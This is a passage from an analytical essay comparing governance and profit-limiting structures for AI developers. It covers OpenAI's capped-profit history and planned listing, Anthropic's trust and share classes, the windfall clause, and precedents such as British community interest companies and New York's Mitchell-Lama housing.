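OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary papers for a stock listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and giving safety and alignment work as the reason (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027.

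Weak demand may also have played a part. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) links the lower fundraising targets to disappointing investor interest, and Anthropic's November listing had priced the company at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected. Altman gave his explanation before that listing, so safety could have been his main reason in September even if the market mattered more by December.

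A listing would make it easier for the nonprofit to turn stock into cash for grants. It could sell ordinary shares and keep its right to appoint directors, because that right comes with the Class N stock. But OpenAI would have a new reason to satisfy the market. A listing is one of the two events that can release Amazon's remaining $35 billion, and the nonprofit's wealth would rise and fall with the daily share price.

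Under the PBC's charter, shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. This power may matter more after a listing. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes against a removal, the removal needs about 90% of the other shareholders' votes when the nonprofit holds 26%, and 86% when it holds 22.3%. If share sales and new funding reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%, the removal would need 78%. The nonprofit could still choose the replacements, but shareholders might remove a director for blocking a profitable release.

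## Limited returns outside AI

OpenAI's caps lasted six and a half years, and the company never had profits to distribute under them. Other businesses have limited their owners' returns for much longer, and investors have come to want more than the rules allowed. The best-documented examples are British community interest companies and subsidised housing in New York, where public authorities set the limits.

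### Community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a British limited company that must use its profits and assets to benefit a community. The first ones registered in 2005. CICs include repair workshops, former parts of the National Health Service and the operator of a ferry to the Isle of Skye. An asset lock stops a CIC from transferring assets for less than they are worth. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another organisation with a similar lock.

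Most CICs have no shareholders. Those that do can pay dividends to private investors, but the original rules capped total dividends at 35% of a company's available profits. They also capped the dividend on each share at the Bank of England's base rate plus five percentage points, applied to the share's paid-up value (the amount originally paid to the company for it). A similar limit applied to loans whose interest depended on the company's performance.

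Because the dividend limit was tied to the base rate, it fell when rates fell, which investors disliked. The base rate was 4.5% in late 2005, which allowed a dividend of 9.5%. It fell to 0.5% in March 2009, which lowered the limit to 5.5%. Civil Society's *Regulator raises CIC dividend cap to 20 per cent* describes CICs as uncompetitive while rates were low. In 2010 the regulator dropped the link and let CICs pay up to 20% of a share's paid-up value. In October 2014 the government removed the limit per share.

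Suppose one investor has paid £10,000 for all the shares in a CIC that has £20,000 of profits available to distribute:

| Rules | Limit per share | Most the investor can receive that year |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules, base rate at 4.5% | 9.5% | £950 |
| Original rules, base rate at 0.5% | 5.5% | £550 |
| From 2010 | 20% | £2,000 |
| From October 2014 | None | £7,000 |

Only the 35% limit on total dividends now applies, so the investor's return depends on the company's profits and no longer on the amount invested. The *Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014* applied the change to every dividend declared from then on, including dividends on shares bought under the stricter limit.

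The CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) gives the reasons for the 2014 change. More than 95% of ordinary companies had shares, compared with fewer than 25% of CICs, and raising the limit in 2010 had not changed this. Of the 8,666 CICs registered in November 2013, only 1,107 had shares that could pay dividends to private investors. Very few had ever declared a dividend, and almost all of those had miscalculated it. The regulator also expected nearly 1,000 CICs to dissolve that year, many of them blaming a lack of investment.

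Founders had a more specific complaint, that a dividend limit based on the paid-up value of shares gives very little to people who paid little for them. The regulator gave the example of a CIC whose four directors each hold a single £1 share. If the CIC makes £2,858, it can distribute £1,000, or £250 to each director. But a limit based on paid-up value, even if raised to 40%, would allow each director only 40p. OpenAI's staff presented the same problem because they received their stakes as pay.

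The regulator had less evidence that the limits were keeping investors away than its confidence suggests. Only 38 organisations and individuals answered the questions about the caps, and just six of them were CICs. Twenty-two, including many funders, found the double limit too cumbersome. Nine disagreed, many of them from the co-operative movement, and some feared that a looser rule would attract people interested mainly in profit. But Stephen Lloyd, a lawyer who helped to devise the CIC, said of the 20% limit, "I think it's mad, I really do," according to Civil Society's *20 per cent CIC cap must be scrapped, insists Stephen Lloyd*.

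Three respondents wanted to raise the 35% limit to 49%, but the regulator kept it because she considered it an integral part of the asset lock. The minister also said in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2014) that the price a CIC pays to buy back its own shares would still be tied to their paid-up value. An investor can therefore collect large dividends from a successful CIC but can't sell the shares back to it at a price that reflects its growth. Venture investors expect to make most of their money by selling shares that have risen in value.

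There is little sign that the change brought in many new shareholders. The *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2014/2015* (2015) attributes a rise in the number of CICs with shares to the new rules, but its figures show a fall from 2,317 to 2,020. The two numbers are probably reversed, since about 1,900 CICs had shares in late 2013. Even if the number rose from 2,020 to 2,317, CICs with shares would have made up 22% of the total both before and after the change.

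Growth in the number of CICs didn't speed up either. According to the *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025), the register grew by 1,507 in the year before the change and by between 1,133 and 1,475 in each of the next five years. The surge began in 2019, and there were 37,081 CICs by March 2025. Most had no shares, so these totals are only a rough test of how the change affected investment. The 2020 paper *The Community Interest Company* found that only 2% of CICs had become large companies and that little had been published about their financial success. Without better data, it is hard to say how much outside equity the looser rules attracted. The rules may have come too late to change the form's reputation, or the remaining limits may have put investors off.

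Enforcement has been light throughout. The CIC regulator received 36 complaints in 2024–25 and opened no formal investigation. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, notes that the Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable fundraising, received about twice as many complaints about CICs over a similar period. The CIC regulator also runs Companies House, the national company register, and has nine part-time staff for CICs. The government plans to merge the office into Companies House, but Preston doubts that this will make supervision stricter.

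### Five per cent housing in Victorian London

Companies that limited investors to low returns attracted private money long before CICs existed. From the 1840s, model-dwellings companies built blocks of flats for London's working families and limited dividends, usually to about 5% a year. The 1845 royal charter of the Metropolitan Association for Improving the Dwellings of the Industrious Classes set a 5% limit. Sydney Waterlow's Improved Industrial Dwellings Company, founded in 1863, paid about the same. Supporters called the approach "five per cent philanthropy".

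British government bonds paid around 3% at the time, so a shareholder who received 5% from rents gave up little compared with a safe investment. The companies often struggled to earn 5% because rents had to cover the cost of land and construction. Even with the limit on returns, the poorest families could not afford the housing, so many of the flats went to skilled workers with steady wages.

Public support helped close the gap. From 1866 the companies could borrow from the government at low rates, and London's authorities later sold them cleared slum land below cost. Councils became the main builders of such housing in the twentieth century. The companies had shown that investors would accept a low limit on a fairly safe income, but these investors were never giving up the chance of a fortune.

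### Mitchell-Lama and the right to leave

New York made a similar bargain with developers but later let them leave it. Its Limited Dividend programme, which began in 1926, offered up to 50 years of property tax relief in exchange for a 6% limit on profits. It produced only about 9,500 homes in New York City. The much larger Mitchell-Lama programme, which dates from 1955, added cheap government loans that could cover up to 95% of a project's cost, according to Thompson (2004). In return, the state limited owners' profits and controlled rents.

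The programme built rental buildings and co-operatives. Landlords owned the rental buildings, and their profits were capped at 6%. Residents owned the co-operatives through shares, which they bought at a restricted price and could not sell at market value.

Lawmakers soon gave owners the right to leave after a set period if they paid off the subsidised mortgage. Thompson dates the exit clause to 1957, while Mironova, Thompson and Stein, in *Testimony*, attribute a 20-year version to Governor Nelson Rockefeller's administration in 1959. Under the rules, buildings with loans made before May 1959 had to stay in the programme for 35 years, and those with later loans for only 20. Mironova and her colleagues, analysts at an anti-poverty organisation, say the purpose was to attract private investors to rental housing. Investors did come, and rental construction overtook co-operative construction.

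The clause mattered more as time passed. Suppose a landlord puts $500,000 into a $10 million building with 200 apartments and borrows the rest. If the 6% limit applies to the landlord's own money, they can earn at most $30,000 a year. They can leave after 20 years, but they will lose tax relief worth $200,000 a year.

| Extra annual rent per apartment after leaving | Extra rent in total | Change in the landlord's annual profit |
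|---|---|---|
| $800 | $160,000 | −$40,000 |
| $1,000 | $200,000 | 0 |
| $3,000 | $600,000 | +$400,000 |

A landlord stays in the program when the market is weak, because the subsidy is worth more than the freedom to raise rents. In a strong market, leaving raises the landlord's profit from $30,000 to $430,000. A cap on returns gives the public something like a call option on gains above the cap, but the exit clause in effect gives that option back to the owner.

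Landlords used the clause much as this example predicts. In *The Decline in Affordable Housing in New York City*, DiNapoli and Bleiwas (2009) counted 139,004 Mitchell-Lama homes built in the city, of which 40,080, or 29%, had left the programme by the end of 2008. Thompson attributed the faster departures of the early 2000s to low interest rates, rising property prices and mortgages nearing their end. According to NLIHC's *Study* (2008), almost 3,600 homes, most of them Mitchell-Lama, left New York's subsidised housing programmes in 2007 as the market weakened, slightly below the recent rate of about 4,000 a year.

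NYU Furman Center's *High-Opportunity Neighborhoods in NYC are Losing Affordable Housing* covers all kinds of subsidised rentals and links the pattern of properties leaving their programmes to a loss of affordable homes in areas with the best schools and lowest crime. The programmes thus lost homes where tenants would have had the most trouble finding another affordable one.

Rentals were far more likely than co-operatives to leave Mitchell-Lama. City Limits reported that the city's Mitchell-Lama rentals fell from about 67,000 in 1990 to 44,000 in 2005, and that another 3,691 left the following year. According to Mironova and her colleagues, only 31,000 rentals remained by 2018, less than half the 1990 number, while the co-operatives had lost about 5,000 of nearly 69,000 homes, or about 7%.

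Co-operative residents could also profit from leaving the programme. Some who sold apartments at Southbridge Towers in Manhattan after it left made hundreds of thousands of dollars, Scofield, Combs and Barr (2022) write. But a co-operative needed two thirds of its residents to agree to leave, while a landlord could decide alone. Many residents wanted to stay in their homes and would have faced higher property taxes. In 2021 the state raised the threshold to 80% and required co-operatives to wait five years after a failed attempt before trying again.

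The approach of an exit date may also have harmed tenants who were still in the programme. Scofield and her colleagues compared safety violations in Mitchell-Lama buildings around the date when owners became free to leave. They found an average of 3.5 additional immediately hazardous violations, such as lead paint or a lack of heating, in the year before, 2.5 in the year itself and 6.35 in the year after. They conclude that some landlords neglect buildings to drive out tenants who pay low rents. They controlled for location, building characteristics and the number of inspections in the city, but they can't show intent, and tenants who fear a sale may simply report more problems.

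Older Limited Dividend projects had no clear right to leave the program, but the state housing agency let some of them do so, despite what Thompson called an "apparent lack of statutory authority". Tenants of one older project, Knickerbocker Village, went to court to stop their landlord from leaving too. Thompson noted that the outcome would affect 4,101 homes.

Keeping buildings in the programme has been expensive. Mironova and her colleagues write that the city saved thousands of rental homes in the 2010s, but that this took billions of dollars of public money for the landlords tenants had been protesting against. The public had already paid for the limit through cheap loans and tax relief, and then paid again to extend it. In 2026, City Limits reported that 93,000 Mitchell-Lama homes remained across the state, about 55% of those built. By then, New York's mayor was proposing a new development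 in the same style.

### Buying investors out at a fixed multiple

Some small companies use private contracts that look more like OpenAI's. In a steward-owned company, a trust or people who work in the business hold the votes and can't sell that control for personal profit. The company can raise money by selling investors non-voting shares, which it later buys back at an agreed multiple of the original price.

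If such a company sells $1 million of these shares with a 3x limit and sets aside $300,000 a year to buy them back, the investors receive $3 million over ten years, an annual return of about 27%. The company then owes them nothing, and its later profits can stay in the business or go to the purpose in its charter. The investors wait longer and earn a lower annual rate if the company grows slowly, and they may lose nearly everything if it fails early.

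Revenue-based finance is similar but takes its payments from sales instead of profits. If an investor provides $1 million in return for 5% of revenue until the payments total $2 million, a company with sales of $8 million a year pays off the claim in five years, which gives the investor an annual return of about 29%. With sales of $4 million, it takes ten years and the return falls to about 15%. The investor doesn't need to wait for a profit or a sale of the company, but the payments can drain cash from a business that is losing money. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, with its reported limit of $38 billion, is a very large contract of this kind.

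The limits are usually low single-digit multiples, so investors need most of their companies to survive. With a 2x limit, they break even at best if half of the companies fail and pay nothing. Such limits suit businesses that already have customers better than research ventures that may take a decade to sell anything.

Indie.vc, an American fund run by Bryce Roberts, offered such terms to start-ups that didn't want to depend on repeated venture rounds. Founders could buy back most of the fund's stake, and the fund's return from these buybacks was capped at three times its investment. Founders were willing to accept the terms, but Roberts stopped making new investments in 2021, saying that the institutions he needed for a larger fund did not share his enthusiasm.

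### Which lessons apply to AI developers

The main reason for caution in comparing these companies with OpenAI is the size of the limits. A CIC shareholder who received the former maximum of 20% every year would need 500 years to collect 100 times their investment, and a shareholder in a model-dwellings company on 5% would need 2,000. Investors who avoided CICs were refusing a low return on a risky small business, which is weak evidence about whether they would refuse a 100x cap on a company that might become one of the largest in the world. Housing investors accepted low limits because rents were fairly predictable and, in New York, the government carried most of the cost. OpenAI offered uncertain growth and had no comparable subsidy.

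The pressure on the limits was much more alike. Officials loosened the CIC rules twice within ten years to attract investment, although no single investor could bargain with them as Microsoft could with OpenAI. New York gave landlords an exit for the same reason. Investors who can put their money elsewhere can still put pressure on a limit set by statute, but changing it is slower and more visible. To remove the limit per share, the CIC regulator consulted the public, published her reasons and needed votes in both houses of Parliament, whereas OpenAI could loosen Microsoft's cap in a private contract.

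New York's experience also suggests that who decides matters as much as the terms. Co-operatives kept most of their homes in the programme partly because ending the limit required a vote by residents who benefited from it. An AI developer couldn't give every member of the public a vote on its caps, but a charity could copy the 80% threshold and the waiting period, so that a bare majority of directors couldn't remove a cap during a difficult funding round. This would delay the removal of a cap but wouldn't prevent it if almost all the directors wanted the money.

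The CIC's surviving rule points to a different design. A limit of 35% on total dividends reserves 65% of profits for the company's purpose from the start, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit had to wait for investors and staff to reach their caps. If OpenAI's 2023 agreements had used the 35% rule, the amounts reserved for the nonprofit's mission would have been very different:

| Total profits | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 terms, with the initial caps | Amount reserved under a 35% limit |
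|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.7 billion | $65 billion |
| $275 billion | $6.1 billion | $179 billion |
| $769 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $650 billion |

The 35% rule reserves more for the mission when total profits are below $769 billion and less when they are above it. It also needs no escalator, because investors' maximum grows with profits. But investors and staff would have received only $35 billion of the first $100 billion in profits, instead of more than $98 billion, and OpenAI might not have raised the money on those terms. A CIC can also meet its obligation by reinvesting the 65% in its own business. An AI developer could spend all of it on more computing power, so the rule would protect the mission only if someone independent had a say in how the company used the money.

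## Other ways to combine outside capital with a public purpose in AI

Several arrangements fall between a pure charity and an ordinary corporation. A return cap limits what owners can earn. Anthropic instead left returns unlimited and changed who chooses its directors. Researchers have also proposed a windfall clause, under which a company promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large.

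| Form | Who receives very large profits | Capital it can raise | Who can stop a harmful decision | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | The charitable purpose | Donations, grants, loans and its own surplus | Its board, or the state attorney general | The board must first notify regulators |
| Capped-profit company (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | The charity, once holders reach their caps | $13 billion from Microsoft alone | The charity's board | The charity's board agrees to new terms |
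| PBC with a trust (Anthropic) | Shareholders, apart from donated stock | About $118 billion from its 2026 listing | A board with a majority chosen by the trust | The trust consents, or founders and staff together overrule it |
| Corporation with a windfall clause (proposed) | Shareholders, less a donation that rises with profits | Probably close to an ordinary corporation | Directors and controlling shareholders | Depends on who has the right to sue |
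| Ordinary corporation (Google) | Shareholders | Stock, debt and its own profits | Directors and controlling shareholders | There is no commitment to undo |

### The charity and the ordinary corporation

As a charity, OpenAI collected $137 million in cash donations. Anthropic received about 860 times as much from its November listing, with $91.6 billion coming from the public and $26.0 billion from seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). It needs money on that scale because it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, as Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A charity can still test other developers' models or study safety on smaller ones, but no donor has offered to pay for a leading developer's data centres.

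Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, so it doesn't have to renegotiate its structure with new investors every year or two. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, says its mission is to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, but no charity or trust can hold Google to that mission. Outside shareholders can't either, because the founders of its parent company, Alphabet, hold a majority of the votes.

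Weiss thinks directors of an ordinary corporation have more freedom to put safety first than it seems. They already have wide discretion, and a start-up can also ask shareholders to sign agreements not to sue them. Investors in Silicon Valley rarely sue anyway, because it would damage their reputations. These protections don't require directors to put safety first, however.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

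Anthropic created its trust in 2023, when it closed its third major funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Anthropic's trust holds Class T shares, which carry no claim on profits. These shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees can now choose and remove four of the seven.

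The trustees do not run the company, and the directors they choose have the same duty as any PBC's directors to balance profit against other interests. These directors may vote to delay a profitable product, but they have no duty to put the mission first. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found it unclear from the company's prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

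The trust also needs its trustees to fill their board seats to have a majority. In October, LessWrong contributor loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted management on a disputed release during those months.

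The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to loops, however, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a related voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trustees can appoint.

Much therefore depends on the trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that Anthropic's founders took part in selecting the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

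### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic described its "novel capital and corporate governance structure" on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. It has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
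| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' single Class F share outvotes them, even on the three directors the trust does not choose. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that owns it.

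Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is unusual, and it can conflict with founder control. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, though the trust will effectively run the company once enough founders have left.

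*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued, before Anthropic published the details, that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. But loops found no such power in the charter in force before the listing, which required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several share classes to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares. The trust is therefore harder to remove than OpenAI's caps were, since outside investors can't do it alone. But it gives little protection against founders whose staff support them, and in November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board.

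Anthropic also kept votes away from its strategic investors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought the $26.0 billion of stock in November as Class N shares, at the same $83 a share that the public paid. But some of them supply the chips and cloud computing that Anthropic depends on, and they could use their supply contracts to influence its decisions.

The terms did not prevent a very large sale. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares above its initial price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That was below the $2 trillion expected earlier, and nobody can tell how much of the gap, if any, was due to the trust. Investors may also have expected the trust to cost them little. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

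The law professor Jesse Fried had warned investors to take the risk more seriously. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, Fried (2026) objected that "mission" directors answer to no investor and can sacrifice profits without clearly helping humanity. He compared them with the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it agreed to let a self-perpetuating group of directors protect the brand's social mission, even at Unilever's expense. Fried called the experiment a "spectacular failure". He wrote in July 2026, three months before Anthropic filed the terms of the founders' share, which weakens his claim that mission directors control the company.

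### Donation pledges and the Public Benefit Fund

Because Anthropic has no return cap, its shareholders keep all the gains on their stock unless they choose to give some away. The seven founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. If the pledges cover all of those shares, they total about $112 billion, or 8% of the company.

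A founder who has pledged to give away 80% keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar, however large the company becomes, whereas a founder above a return cap keeps nothing. The pledge therefore weakens the personal motive for profit equally in ordinary decisions and in gambles on enormous success. But a founder who cares about the causes receiving the money still has a reason to want more of it. The pledges also don't limit outside investors' returns.

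Anthropic's employees can also pledge shares, and the company matches their donations. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), about half the staff take part, and the matching programme cost $541 million in 2025, about 4% of operating expenses.

In October 2026 Anthropic itself also committed shares, putting 846.8 million Class N shares, 5% of its stock, into a new Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff programme together cover roughly 20% of its shares. If the founders' part is about 8%, staff pledges and matching make up the remaining 7%.

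The board may add up to another 2% each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offering price, so the first milestone is $124.50. The price must have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. If Anthropic's share price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones, and the fund could receive up to about 15% of the company in all. Issuing the additional shares would shrink every other holder's stake by about a tenth, which is small compared with a 900% gain in the share price.

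Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) presents the fund as an alternative to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives. The fund could make large donations to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The fund is much less independent than OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic owns it outright through an ordinary company instead of a charity, and says this gives it more flexibility. The board decides where the money goes until it approves a governance structure, and it may donate or sell the shares. The board also decides whether to add anything beyond the first 5%, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit had a contractual right to the surplus above the caps.

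### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit themselves to large donations before any of them has a serious chance of earning extreme profits. At that stage, a company gives up little in expectation by signing. The donation would depend on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

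| Part of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The 1% rate applies to profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and the 20% rate to the rest. In billions of dollars, the company would owe:

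0.01 × (2,680 − 268) + 0.20 × (5,000 − 2,680) = 488.12

That is just under 10% of its profit. The clause applies before the company divides its profit among shareholders, so it reduces each shareholder's return by the same proportion. A return cap, by contrast, depends on what each investor paid.

Suppose the company earns and pays out $5 trillion a year for ten years, world output stays the same, and two investors each own 1%. The early investor paid $10 million and would have a 100x cap, while the late investor paid $10 billion and would have a 10x cap.

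| | No limit | Windfall clause | Return caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investor receives | $500 billion | $451 billion | $1 billion |
| Late investor receives | $500 billion | $451 billion | $100 billion |
| Public purpose receives from the two stakes | 0 | $98 billion | $899 billion |

If the company earned only $200 billion a year, it would owe nothing under the clause. Under the caps, the late investor would be below the limit and keep the full $20 billion, but $19 billion of the early investor's $20 billion would go to the charity. The clause therefore raises far less than the caps in both cases. But investors should be much more willing to accept it, because they would keep more than half of the profits in every bracket that matters to them.

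O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to have a reason to earn more, so the clause shares wealth without restraining the company. Even in the top bracket, shareholders keep 50 cents of each extra dollar, which gives them almost the same motive as ordinary shareholders to launch a risky product.

*The Windfall Clause* estimates that the clause's expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The estimate is for a company with a 1% chance of earning windfall profits from 2060 onwards, and it discounts future payments at 10% a year. Those assumptions actually give about $1 billion. The comparison also favors the clause's critics, since it sets the entire cost of a permanent commitment against a single year of donations.

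The clause's low expected cost is central to the legal argument. American courts generally let directors give to charity if the company might benefit, and they judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but the options were a reasonable award when Facebook granted them.

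One objection is that governments should tax such profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But a single company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. They also worry that companies would use contractual loopholes or accounting to avoid paying. For example, a developer could spend its profits on more computing power and stay below the threshold for years.

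The clause would be easiest to evade if nobody outside the company had the right to enforce it. A company could give that right to a charity when signing, but the charity's directors would face the same pressure to renegotiate that OpenAI's directors faced.

No leading AI developer is known to have adopted a windfall clause. Anthropic's fund comes closest, because its stake can grow as the company does. But the fund receives stock instead of a share of annual profits, its milestones are not tied to the size of the world economy, and the board can decline to add to it. Anthropic would owe nothing under the clause today, because it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

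### Conduct at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

If these structures matter, companies with different ones should behave differently when profit and the public interest conflict. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) tests this by comparing the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. All three say that AI's effects on society are too important to leave to commercial incentives alone.

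She concludes that all three nevertheless follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". The cost of training and running AI systems forces them to keep raising money, which weakens whatever the structure was meant to protect. Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary published two weeks before the full report, adds that approaching stock market listings have increased the pressure.

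Fried fears that mission directors will sacrifice profits. Lévesque has the opposite worry, because she finds that the companies do not. Her comparison fits much of OpenAI's history, including its repeated concessions to investors over the caps. But it covers only three companies, which differ in age, size and sources of money as well as in structure. Outsiders can also see a product that a company launched more easily than one it quietly delayed. Her conclusion covers every conflict between mission and money, so one clear exception would count against it.

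OpenAI tried to free its business from its nonprofit's control and failed. Its leaders said they needed the change to secure more investment, according to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), but they dropped the plan while the attorneys general were examining it. The attorneys general had that power only because a charity controlled the company, and an ordinary corporation could have reorganised without asking them.

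The case is limited as evidence because public criticism and Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI, and the investors still got the caps removed. OpenAI then raised $122 billion with the nonprofit in control, so keeping that arrangement may have hurt the company less than its leaders had claimed. Still, the leaders had wanted to end the nonprofit's control for financial reasons, and the company's structure helped to prevent that.

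Evidence about safety decisions is weaker, since the two release delays OpenAI's safety committee requested may have been minor. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. She also warned that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. There is no comparable public record of Anthropic's trust changing a decision about a model.

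### Whether governments should encourage or require these forms

Weiss argues that a structure deserves public support only if it leads companies to take safety and ethics more seriously than they otherwise would, and does not lose them so much capital and talent that society is worse off overall. He thinks the best-known examples struggle to meet either condition. He advises policymakers to be sceptical both of requiring such structures and of intervening whenever a company retreats from one. He says they should first look at who actually holds power in each company, including those who supply its money, computing and expertise.

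He adds that outside directors can fail through ignorance as well as weakness. Some unsafe decisions come from greed, but others come from not understanding a technical risk, which a founder may understand better than an outsider who cares more about the public. A law that moved power from founders to outsiders could therefore lead to fewer unsafe decisions made out of greed but more made out of ignorance.

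Events since then have weakened the second part of Weiss's case, at least for structures that limit control instead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI each raised more than $100 billion in 2026 while bodies with a public mission had the power to choose most or all of their directors. But both companies are exceptional, as he would point out, so their success doesn't show that an unknown start-up could raise money on the same terms.

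Much of the cost of a profit cap comes from competition. A capped company has to offer investors a much larger stake when a rival is selling uncapped stock with the same prospects. A law that capped returns at every developer would remove that competition. OpenAI adopted its cap voluntarily, without this protection, so its experience is a poor guide to what a general requirement would cost.

The reply to Weiss is even stronger when a company already has such a structure. *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to protect what a particular charity already owned and to preserve a duty to the public that officials could enforce, not to impose capped profits on every start-up. Even if a new company should be free to choose ordinary stock, it doesn't follow that a charity should be free to give up its claim on a company built with its donations. Following Weiss's advice to examine who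 really holds power also requires someone with the authority to ask, which the attorneys general had at OpenAI but would not have had at Google.

A general requirement to cap returns would be harder to design. A national law would not bind developers abroad, and investors could move their money to those developers. A law that capped only new investors' returns would also have very little effect on Google, which can pay for its AI research without new investors.
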